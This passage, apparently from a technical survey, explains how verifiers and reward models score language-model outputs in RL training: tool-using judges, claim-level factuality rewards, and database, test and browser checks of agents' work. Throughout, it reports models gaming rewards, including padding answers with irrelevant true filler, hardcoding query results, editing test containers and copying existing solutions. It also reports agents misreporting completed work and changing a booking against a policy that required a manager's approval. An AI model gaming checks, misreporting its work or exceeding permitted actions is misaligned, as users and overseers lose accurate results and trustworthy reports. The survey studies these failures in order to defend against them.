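| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 58.5% |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 68.8% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 53.0% | 80.8% |
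| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 75.7% |

Access to Python barely helped until the model had learned to use it, and in pointwise scoring it even lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 61.1% to 56.7%. Nearly two thirds of TIR-Judge's lead over RM-R1 comes from IFEval, whose constraints, like the letter count above, can be checked with Python. RM-R1 scored higher on graduate-level science, where Python can redo calculations but can't supply facts about chemistry.

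The training itself also improved the judge, so Xu and colleagues repeated it on the same data without code execution. The text-only judge did worse on reasoning and instruction following but slightly better on chat and safety.

You et al. compared five judges that use tools or several cooperating models with three text-only judges and found that neither kind was consistently better. TIR-Judge led on RM-Bench with 83.7%, almost ten points above the best text-only judge. On JudgeBench, they list it at 66.7%, just below RM-R1's 67.7%. However, the TIR-Judge paper by Xu et al. reports 72.0% for the pairwise version, so the order on JudgeBench depends on which figure is right. You et al. also note that these benchmarks only partly measure how well a judge gathers evidence, because they present fixed pairs of responses.

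When picking the best of several answers, TIR-Judge beat RRM, a text-only judge, by 3.9 to 6.7 points on competition mathematics and difficult programming. Its developers had not yet used it to train a policy.

### When a judge should call a tool

Findeis and colleagues measured how much tools help on different kinds of task. Most of their judges used GPT-4 models to choose the better of two responses.

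On long factual texts with one to three planted errors, web search raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge with a very short prompt from 63% to 81%. But with a longer prompt that had the judge write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without tools, and search added only two points. On hard programming problems, running the code raised accuracy from 38% to 72% even when the judge had the longer prompt. Judges without tools did worse than guessing on these problems because they favored wrong programs by GPT-4 over correct ones from the original dataset.

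The results for mathematics were mixed. Tools raised accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6% on one set of problems, but on a set that GPT-4o had failed, the longer prompt alone beat every judge with tools. On easy programs, where GPT-4-style judges were already right more than 97% of the time, running code lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Tools seem to help most when the judge would otherwise be guessing and the tool's result settles the question. When the judge is already right nearly every time, a tool mostly adds opportunities for error.

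A judge that can call tools has to decide whether to use one before it sees the tool's result. In the system that Findeis and colleagues built, a language model answers fixed questions about each response, such as whether running code would help check it. If no tool seems useful, the system passes the pair of responses to an ordinary judge. It did so for at most 2.2% of pairs in the three areas they had built tools for, and for 73.9% of general chat and safety pairs. Accuracy on the general chat and safety pairs fell by about two points at worst.

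The researchers then read 30 cases in which the system had used a tool and still chosen wrongly. It had used the wrong tool in nine of them. For example, when the right response to a dangerous request was a refusal, the system sometimes fact-checked both responses and chose the more accurate one. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong with or without tools. Findeis and colleagues advise activating a tool only on a narrow range of tasks where it is very likely to help. They also tried giving GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the set questions and separate steps. Accuracy did not noticeably improve, and the model often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

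Choosing the right check can matter as much as having it available. When Peng and colleagues chose the checks for each test by hand instead of using their system's router, the Llama 3 8B version improved from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench. The GPT-4o mini version, whose router selections were already better, gained only about two points.

Newer models still call tools at the wrong times. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made some unnecessary calls and skipped some necessary ones. Several models used a calculator on nearly every problem in a synthetic arithmetic set, including problems where it made their results worse. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge also has to decide when to call a tool.

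Time is another reason to be selective. *AgentV-RL* (2026) describes a verifier that splits a solution into claims and checks them in two directions, with Python available. It used 8,349 tokens, 11.3 rounds, 1.6 tool calls and 323 seconds, apparently per solution. One GRPO step with 128 prompts and eight responses to each needs 1,024 verdicts, which would take about 92 hours at that speed if run one after another. Since the verifier made fewer than two tool calls in eleven rounds, it probably spent most of its time generating text. TIR-Judge was no slower than text-only judges, because its developers fine-tuned it on its shortest correct judgements.

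*RLAR* (2026) avoids some of the extra work by having an agent write a scoring program for a type of task, which training can then reuse. Of 118 programs, 112 ran without changes, though a program that runs correctly can still score the wrong thing. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept the extra work in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* to get a fuller record. Their verifier returns the evidence from its checks instead of a score.

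### The labels behind the judge

Computing R_c requires knowing in advance which response is better, so the researchers trained TIR-Judge on about 26,000 labeled examples. For helpfulness and safety, the labels were human preferences. For mathematics and checkable instructions, the researchers sampled responses from open models and sorted them using reference answers or checking programs.

The version without demonstrations, TIR-Judge-Zero, alternates between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own successful judgements. A judgement counts as successful only if it agrees with a stored label, although Xu and colleagues describe the method as learning to use tools without supervision. TIR-Judge-Zero did about as well as a version that first imitated Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from Google.

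Exact answers supply good labels, but a program could have scored the policy directly on most tasks that have them. For a biography, the labels would have to come from people, who also miss errors. On the long factual texts in Findeis and colleagues' experiment, human annotators picked the response without the planted errors only 77% of the time, not counting ties. With their choices as labels, a judge that used search to find the errors and always chose the correct response would have earned a reward of 0 on almost a quarter of the pairs.

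## Scoring factual claims against retrieved evidence

A verifier can work without human labels by checking each statement in a single response against retrieved documents. The share of statements that pass can serve directly as a reward.

### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a response says, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910." Everything is right except the last date, which should be 1911. A single verdict on the sentence would hide this, so a language model first splits it into atomic claims, single factual statements that a reader could check alone:

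- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Marie Curie was born in 1867.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910.

Each claim must make sense on its own, so the model also replaces words like "she" with names. The verifier then writes a search query for each claim and retrieves passages. A language model reads each claim with its passages and labels the claim supported or not supported. Two of the three claims are supported, so the score is 0.67. If the model had put the prize and its date in separate claims, three of four claims would be supported and the same sentence would score 0.75.

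Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the score of a response y as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where A_y is the list of atomic claims in y and C is a chosen source, in their case English Wikipedia. The formula measures support from that source, which is not quite the same as truth. It also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong nationality costs no more than a wrong middle name.

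Human annotators checked model-written biographies of 183 people, at a cost of about $4 per response. They found support for 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from Perplexity AI, which could search the web. Two annotators labeled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

Min and colleagues report that their automatic version came within two percentage points of the human scores, but this holds only for the best version for each system. The version that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for Perplexity AI. These figures also compare averages over many responses, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. GRPO compares individual responses, so fewer of these mistakes cancel out.

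The same experiment shows why the verifier needs documents. When ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's claims from memory, it accepted 82.1% of them, nearly twice the share that humans accepted. When given retrieved passages, it accepted 47.6%.

Two later verifiers, SAFE and BAFE, searched the web instead of Wikipedia. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, as an agent that splits a response into facts and searches for evidence on each. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports a case where repetitive search snippets led SAFE to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. BAFE ran one search per claim, compared with SAFE's five, and agreed with human annotators more often.

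VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could verify, leaving out material such as opinions. Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 passages, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. This comparison tested how well the systems extracted claims, not whether their verdicts on those claims were right.

This checking is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore took about 100 seconds to check an average response, which had 14 sentences and yielded 23 claims. Each such response required 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verification model.

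### Adding detail and relevance to precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper first released in 2025, built a GRPO reward around VeriScore:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{ref}]$$

T is the number of claims in the response y, and F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. The last term adds μ if the model from before training, acting as judge, rates y better than y_ref, its own answer. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

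A model can maximize precision, the share of its claims that are supported, by stating one fact it is sure of and stopping. The detail term, λ·log(1+F), rewards additional supported claims at a diminishing rate. But a model can also earn this reward with true claims that are irrelevant to the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers added the relevance term, which compares the response with y_ref, to prevent this.

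The table shows scores for three invented responses to a request for a chemist's biography, using λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and natural logarithms. Only the detailed biography is assumed to beat the reference response.

| Response | Precision, F/T | F/(T+1) | Detail term | Relevance term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim about the chemist | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.507 |
| Biography, 18 of 20 claims true | 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.029 | 0.1 | 0.987 |
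| General facts about chemistry, 29 of 30 true | 0.97 | 0.935 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.969 |

The single-claim response ranks first on precision alone, and the biography ranks last. The biography scores far higher than the single-claim response under the full reward, and most of the change comes from the 1 in the denominator. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when a response contains no claims, but it also halves the score of a one-claim response while hardly affecting one with many claims.

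The general facts about chemistry come closer, scoring only 0.018 below the biography. They would have scored higher than the biography if it had lost its comparison with the reference.

Adding a claim that is supported with probability p changes the expected precision term from F/(T+1) to (F+p)/(T+2), which is an increase only if p is greater than F/(T+1). For the biography above, the policy gains only from claims that are more than 86% likely to pass. This discourages guessing, as intended. But a statement such as "chemists study matter" is almost certain to pass, so adding it raises the precision term of nearly any response.

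### Results on six benchmarks

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to verify one response from two minutes to under five seconds by running the work in parallel. They sent the requests for all sentences to the model together instead of one at a time, and did the same with the searches and the verdicts. The amount of work per response stayed about the same, and they ran copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 high-end graphics processors.

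They began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on its own most precise responses to about 3,000 questions, and then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more. The share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average over six benchmarks, and the number of supported claims per response rose by 23%. The table shows the results for different combinations of terms. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

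| Terms in the reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All terms (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All terms (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

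The model with the highest share of supported claims had the worst win rate, because it filled its answers with true but general statements. The researchers therefore chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so the headline results come from a reward without the detail term. Precision alone did not shorten the answers here, perhaps because the extra 1 in the denominator already penalized very short ones.

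Fine-tuning alone, without GRPO, supplied 10.9 of the 23.1 points gained in precision, though it reduced the number of supported claims. Adding DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore brought the share of supported claims to 67.8%, almost the same as GRPO, but with a win rate of only 37.8%. The main benefit of GRPO with the relevance term was keeping the answers useful.

The researchers used VeriScore for both the reward and the final measurement, though they ran it with a different model each time. No human checked the responses. If the trained model learned a habit that raises its score whichever model runs VeriScore, without making its responses more factual, the results would look like an improvement in factuality, and only the win rate might reveal the problem.

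### An independent attempt to reproduce the gains

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported retraining five factuality methods, including this one, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Their run of this method raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual prompts, where the original paper reports gains of about 20. But they trained for only 400 steps, 11% of the published amount, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The reward hardly rose during the run. With so little training, the result doesn't show whether the published gain is real.

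Filler claims are supported by evidence but do not address the prompt. They appeared in about two fifths of the long responses from every method that answered at length, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this response a score of 0.93. The response to a request for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

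Both examples come from a run without the relevance term. Including it would have changed little, because it is worth at most 0.1, and a second run with the term behaved similarly. VeriScore does not check relevance. SAFE did, but Amatya and colleagues explain that VeriScore's developers objected to that step because it also removed many verifiable claims.

These results show that filler raises the reward, but not that training taught the model to write it. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4.1 points for the model trained with this reward and by 6.8 points for the untrained model. On general factual prompts, precision fell by 15.3 points for the trained model and 12.7 for the untrained one. The two-fifths estimate may also be too high, since human annotators confirmed only 55% of the labels that marked a claim as irrelevant. The original paper gives better evidence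 that a model can learn to exploit this weakness, because the win rate fell to 36.9% with the reward for precision and detail.

VeriScore also counts some claims it should not. It counted the claim that a woman was "a community leader" twice because the second copy used "an" instead of "a", and it labeled bare song titles as supported facts.

### Rewarding only responses without a contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) scored each response as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise. Before training, they saved up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a search program selected the eight most relevant passages from these pages, and the language model Qwen3-32B compared them with the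 response in one pass. This method scored responses two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

Adding filler can't raise this reward, because a response that passes stays at 1 and one that contains an error stays at 0 however many true statements it includes. But the incentive to say little is even stronger than with precision. The biography with 18 true claims out of 20 gets 0 if the verifier notices either error, while the response with a single true claim gets 1, and so does "I don't know." If each claim had an independent 95% chance of passing, a response with 20 claims would pass only 36% of the time.

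GRPO's penalty for drifting away from the original model keeps the answers informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the policy wrote very short answers. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B's biographies also shrank, from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped incorrect claims. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

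They also trained the same model with VeriScore as the reward. In long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of chat answers. The score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. This baseline appears to have used VeriScore without a relevance term, so the full reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues may not cause the same drop.

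The reward's binary form seems to matter as well as the check itself. When the same verifier instead rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy learned to write in styles that received higher ratings. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested both rewards again and found almost no difference between them. Their measure combines precision with the number of supported claims. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training with VeriScore and 65.8 with the binary reward. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.5, 68.0 and 68.1 respectively. The measure gives less credit for precision that comes from saying less, which may explain part of the disagreement over Qwen3-8B. Luo and colleagues also used these rewards as baselines for their own method, and researchers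 often tune baselines less carefully than their own methods.

One method uses VeriScore only to prepare training data. It labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and the model learns to write these labels itself and to leave unreliable steps out of its answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1.

### KLCF searches before training

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does all its retrieval before reinforcement learning begins. Its system, KLCF, samples eight responses to each prompt from the original model, extracts the claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a list of facts that a good answer should contain. KLCF also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates, without searching, how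 likely a claim is to be true.

During training, a verifier compares each response with the stored list. If N_c facts agree with the response, N_x contradict it and N_m are missing from it, the rewards are

$$R_{recall} = \frac{N_c}{N_c + N_x + N_m}, \qquad R_{precision} = \frac{N_c}{N_c + N_x}$$

A truthfulness reward averages the small model's estimates over all claims in the response. The best mix weighted recall and precision at one quarter each and truthfulness at one half. KLCF also adds smaller rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length.

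Suppose the list for the chemist contains 20 facts. A biography states 14 of them, contradicts one and omits five, and its claims have an average truthfulness of 0.85. Its three main rewards add up to 0.175 + 0.233 + 0.425 = 0.83. A response that states a single listed fact with a truthfulness of 0.95 gets 0.74. A response made up of general chemistry facts with the same truthfulness gets 0.48 because it matches nothing on the list. KLCF therefore penalizes off-topic answers much more heavily than the relevance term does. But padding a good biography with safe statements can still raise its average truthfulness.

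Each part of the reward makes up for a weakness in the other. Training the Qwen2.5-14B model on truthfulness alone raised its FActScore on biographies from 46.8% to 69.6%, but on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.8% of the time. With the list alone, the judge preferred the trained model 95.0% of the time, but its FActScore reached only 48.8%. The best mix of the two reached a FActScore of 61.2%, and the judge preferred the resulting model 94.6% of the time. These comparisons were fairly easy to win because the original model was a raw pretrained model with ten example answers in its prompt.

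When training started from a distilled reasoning model, GRPO with FActScore as its reward scored higher than KLCF on biographies, at 57.6% compared with 55.7%. But KLCF's answers to LongFact prompts contained far more supported facts.

After a one-time preparation of 20 hours, KLCF scored a response in 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore when both ran in parallel. However, the list contains only facts that the original model could already state. KLCF can therefore train a model to express more of its knowledge, but does little to encourage claims that none of the eight samples contained.

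### When the evidence is missing, wrong or unclear

VeriScore scores a true claim without evidence the same as a false one, so the choice of source strongly affects the score. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims twice, first with web search and then against each person's Wikipedia article. For the untrained model, precision, the share of claims supported by the source, fell from 35.1% with web search to 14.0% with Wikipedia. The ranking of the training methods also changed.

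A verifier can also misread the evidence it finds. Two annotators labeled 300 claims using the search results. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its main error is therefore to reject claims that the evidence supports. A policy trained on these verdicts would probably learn to leave out some true facts, particularly those that take careful reading to confirm.

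A search can miss the context needed to check a claim. In Min and colleagues' data, annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported. Wikipedia confirms it in the article on the newspaper, but not in the article on Arbore. Shared names cause the opposite error, because a page about the wrong person can appear to confirm a claim.

Sources can also be wrong or out of date. Wikipedia's article on the film director Sajid Nadiadwala listed one award for his film *Kick* in a table but credited him with several in the text. KLCF's copy of Wikipedia can't be used to confirm anything that happened after July 2025, and the saved pages used for the binary reward will also become outdated. A model that correctly names a new officeholder could lose reward for contradicting an old page.

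For other claims, no page has the answer. One biography said the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, which his Wikipedia article neither supported nor contradicted. VeriScore would count this claim against the response if the rest of the web had no evidence either way, whereas the binary reward would not penalize it. A policy trained with the binary reward could therefore invent details about obscure people without penalty. Chen, Asai and colleagues' policy does not seem to have done this much, since their final test counted unsupported claims as errors and the error rate still fell sharply.

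A verifier could instead have a third label for claims that the evidence does not settle. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search for evidence and then answer "support", "refute" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, a correct answer earned full credit only if the model had also found all the stored evidence, which discouraged lucky guesses. Accuracy on the label and evidence together rose by up to 30 percentage points. But larger models tended to avoid "not enough info", because they were more confident in a definite verdict. The training data may also have been unusually clear-cut, since it included only the roughly 70% of claims for which GPT-4o had given exactly the right label and evidence.

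## Checking agents' work by running it and inspecting the result

An agent often changes something outside the conversation, such as a codebase, a web page or a hotel booking. Its closing message may describe that change wrongly, so a verifier has to inspect the result itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that for coding agents this checking has become harder than producing the work. It says a verifier should use few enough resources to run throughout training, capture what the user actually wanted, and stay reliable when a policy trains against its verdicts. Across the four kinds of verifier the team tried, the less exactly a task is specified, the more the verifier has to rely on a model's judgement.

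### Comparing the records with a target

The most exact check is possible when the whole result sits in a database. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that tests agents on office errands such as refunds and insurance claims. For each attempt, ThinkingBox restores a small database to a fixed starting state. The agent then talks to a simulated user and calls tools that read and change the records. When the conversation ends, a program works out what changed and runs the task's checks:

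$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T, e, \rho)$$

Here s_T is the final state, e is the list of changes, ρ is the record of the attempt, and each check c_i returns 1 or 0. Because the formula multiplies the checks, a single failure makes the reward 0. The agent may take any route to the right state, but it fails if it also changes something it shouldn't.

In one task, a traveler asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The booking and payments should therefore not change. According to Microsoft's post *ThinkingBox* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change anyway in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveler it was done. The traveler got what they asked for, so a check that ignored the policy would have counted this as a success.

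Microsoft then used the same verdict as a GRPO reward and described the training in *Turning Database Grading into RL Rewards*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean account of that post, reports that the researchers first ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task. They kept the 187 tasks on which it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, because GRPO provides no training signal when all runs in a group receive equal rewards. After 50 training steps, they ran the model 20 times on each of 507 other tasks.

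| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

The trained model left the hotel booking alone all 20 times. Training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time, and the number of tasks it solved at least once fell slightly. It is still far less consistent than GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in fewer attempts overall (58.31%) but solved 231 tasks every time. It is also unclear how far the training carries over to new kinds of work, because Microsoft's post presents the 507 tasks as coming from different domains than the training tasks, but PyTorchKR found that the instructions published with the code describe the domains as the same.

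An all-or-nothing reward gives nearly correct attempts the same score as complete failures. *StateForge* (2026) gives partial credit for each intended change and subtracts a penalty for unintended ones, so an agent earns the full state reward only for an exact match. *LOGIGEN* (2026) adds a reward for each step that brings the database closer to the target. *BIRD-RL* (2026) describes extra scores, such as a judge's rating, that apply only to attempts that pass none of the tests.

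An exact match doesn't rule out bad work, because an agent that deletes a record and later restores it leaves a final state that looks untouched. To catch this, the training system in *Learning What to Change* (2026) saves a copy of the workspace after every tool call.

The agent can also produce the right result without doing the computation. In *EnvLunch* (2026), the agent received a database and a result, and had to write queries that would produce that result. It learned to write the result into the query as a constant, and accuracy on held-out tasks fell to 16.8%, from 28.1% for the untrained model. *EnvLunch* fixed this by running each submission on altered copies of the database that the agent never saw, with some rows deleted and some numbers rescaled. A constant gives the wrong answer on those copies, and accuracy reached 46.1% when they were used.

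### What counts as evidence

All these checks depend on two conditions. The evidence has to come from what actually ran, and it has to be current.

An agent's own account of its work doesn't count as evidence, because evidence must come from what ran. In another ThinkingBox attempt, an agent told a traveler that it had added their request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field was still empty. A judge that read only the message would have approved the attempt. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has verifiers go by the database when both it and the transcript bear on a requirement, because an agent can easily write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. Verifiers still need the transcript for requirements that leave no record in the database, such as asking the customer to confirm before a refund.

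A program's output is no more reliable than the agent's own account if the agent can edit the program. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official verifiers ran their tests inside a container that the agent could modify, and accepted whatever results the tests produced.

Evidence is current if it shows what the agent changed in this attempt and the state it left at the end. Records from before the attempt don't qualify. For example, if an agent has to file an expense report and the database already holds an old one, a verifier that checks only whether a report exists will reward the agent even if it does nothing.

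Test logs can also be out of date. An agent might run the tests, pass them all, and then break the program by editing another file. The log is genuine but describes an earlier version of the code, so the verifier should run the tests itself after the agent stops. Parallel attempts cause a similar problem if they share a database. If one attempt cancels a booking, another that did nothing will appear to have cancelled it. ThinkingBox avoids this by giving each attempt an isolated session.

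### Running tests on a codebase

A codebase has no single correct final state, so the verifier checks it by running tests. The Qwen team builds its tasks from changes that programmers made to public software. A pipeline separates each change into the repair and its tests, then restores the code to how it was before the repair. It keeps the tests only if they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent receives the old code and a description of the problem, and earns its reward if its own repair passes the tests.

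Tests that distinguish these two versions may still not match the instructions. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some tests required the agent to reproduce a typo from the original repair. The team therefore had an agent inspect each task before training. Measured against human labels, the version of this agent that best detected mismatched tests had an F1 score of 81% for detecting them and 91% for judging whether the instructions were clear. Training on the tasks that this agent approved improved results on two coding benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

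Even good tests don't show how the agent came up with its repair. In 4.32% of training attempts, the agent retrieved an existing solution, for instance from the internet. These attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts, so looking up the answer was rewarded more often. The team added a monitor that searches the log of commands, network requests and edits for known shortcuts and lowers the reward when it finds one.

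Across three benchmarks, the policy trained without the monitor passed 40.22% of attempts without a detected shortcut, compared with 60.53% for the policy trained with it. The share that passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The total pass rate therefore fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so ranking by test results alone would have favored the policy trained without the monitor. However, the same kind of monitoring supplied both the training penalty and the final measurement, so any shortcut it can't detect counts as clean work.

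### A judge that operates the web page

A web page can load without errors and still have a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen team first tried a static judge, which reads the source code, looks at screenshots and scores the page against a checklist averaging 25.9 items. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for training, because GRPO compares individual responses.

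When a policy trained against static judges, it wrote longer and longer styling and script code, and its scores rose. A static judge can check whether the source contains code that looks as if it would open a menu, but not whether the menu opens. More code makes more checklist items look finished, and code that does nothing when the page runs lowers the score little or not at all.

In the team's interactive judge, a planning model first reads the page's structure and the checklist, then lists actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens. A judge model then scores frames from the recording, along with the source code, against the checklist. A menu that never opens now counts as a failure, even if the policy wrote a lot of code for it.

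Training with this judge gave higher test scores than either static version, and the pages did not keep getting longer. The team also used the judge to pick the best of four responses for fine-tuning, which raised an intermediate model's human evaluation score from 78 to 84. The protection against padding may be incomplete because the judge still reads the source code. The planner writes its whole list before seeing any result, so it can't adapt if the first click opens an unexpected window. The team accepted this because an agent that chose each action in turn would cost more and accumulate mistakes.

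### Learning from users' reactions

The person who asked for the work knows best whether it is what they wanted, but rarely gives it a score. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's engineers worked with a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. "No, revert it" is a rejection, while moving on to a new request may imply approval. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were rejections, only 3.5% were approvals, and 76.6% were neither.

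The team then trained a model to make the approved stretches of work more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The model solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was larger on an internal benchmark, 28.1% against 14.8%. Discarding the rejected stretches lowered the average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, apparently because those stretches still contained useful material.

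Users' reactions can't replace the other verifiers in GRPO, because GRPO scores responses that the policy has just sampled and nobody has used yet. Users can also be unfair, for example when they reject work that followed their instructions, so the labeling model recorded separately whether each reaction was reasonable.

### An agent that examines a whole codebase

The least exact of these checks is used for tasks such as building a complete software library from a written specification. Programmers would organize such a library in different ways, so tests written in advance can't cover every design. The Qwen team gave an evaluator agent the specification and the finished codebase. The agent turned the specification into a checklist, inspected and ran the code, and returned an overall score and the share of checklist items that passed.

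The team measured the evaluator on 104 tasks that came with their own test suites. Each task had up to four codebases, written by different models. The table shows how often the evaluator gave its highest score to the codebase that did best on the tests. It also shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the evaluator ranks every pair of codebases as the tests do and −1 if it reverses every pair.

| Main change to the evaluator's instructions | Chose the best codebase | Kendall's τ |
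|---|---|---|
| Run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| Also test the whole program from end to end | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| Don't repair the code, rely on its own tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| Read only the parts that matter | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| Follow long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures | 59.6% | 0.471 |

The third row addresses odd behavior by the evaluator, which sometimes fixed bugs before grading the code or argued that a failed test didn't matter because the program's different behavior was acceptable. The last row shows that adding more instructions eventually made the evaluator worse.

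Even the best version of the evaluator failed to pick the best codebase a third of the time. The average gap in test score between its choice and the best available codebase was 0.089, slightly larger than the first version's 0.086. The team says that the overall score tracked the tests much better than the share of checklist items did, but in its results the overall score did better only for the last two versions, and by small margins. The evaluator still selected training data that worked better than a random sample.

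### Why the verifier has to keep improving

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward will keep working as a policy improves. Every verifier measures a proxy for what the user wants. At first, the policy raises its score by doing better work. Later, nearly all its responses may pass, leaving GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. Or the policy may keep raising its score by exploiting the gap between the proxy and what the user wants. In both cases, training stops helping until someone improves the verifier, and the same problems eventually return.

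The coding experiment fits this account. Without the monitor, the policy kept passing tests while its rate of clean solutions fell sharply late in training. In the monitored run, an agent reviewed recent attempts after each stretch of training, and the team added new shortcuts to the monitor's list. But the experiment compared an updated monitor only with no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed.

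Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOpt*, came closer to testing that, although they changed the tasks along with the verifiers. They had a coding agent build training environments for a small model, Qwen3-4B, which averaged 22.08% on three benchmarks before training. Training on environments that were built once and never revised left the score at 22.10%. When the agent revised the environments every round without special guidance, the score fell to 20.34%. When the researchers also made the agent trace each environment to an observed weakness, test it and review what the model had learned, the score rose by 16.22 points.

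The argument seems weakest for tasks like the hotel booking. If the target state captures everything that matters, a stronger policy can't exploit the check, though the task may become too easy for the policy to learn anything from it.

### Having an agent write the verifier

Writing and revising verifiers by hand is slow. In the Veritas system, a coding agent receives a task and the starting state of its environment, and writes a program to judge attempts that don't exist yet. It sees no reference solution. Zhang and colleagues give it three kinds of help:

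- a list of the evidence that the verifier will receive, so that it doesn't check for things it can't see
- a searchable library of 19,603 rules that tasks often leave unstated, used when the verifier can read the transcript
- nine general principles, such as failing an attempt that does nothing and checking the type of an error instead of its exact wording

If the program crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

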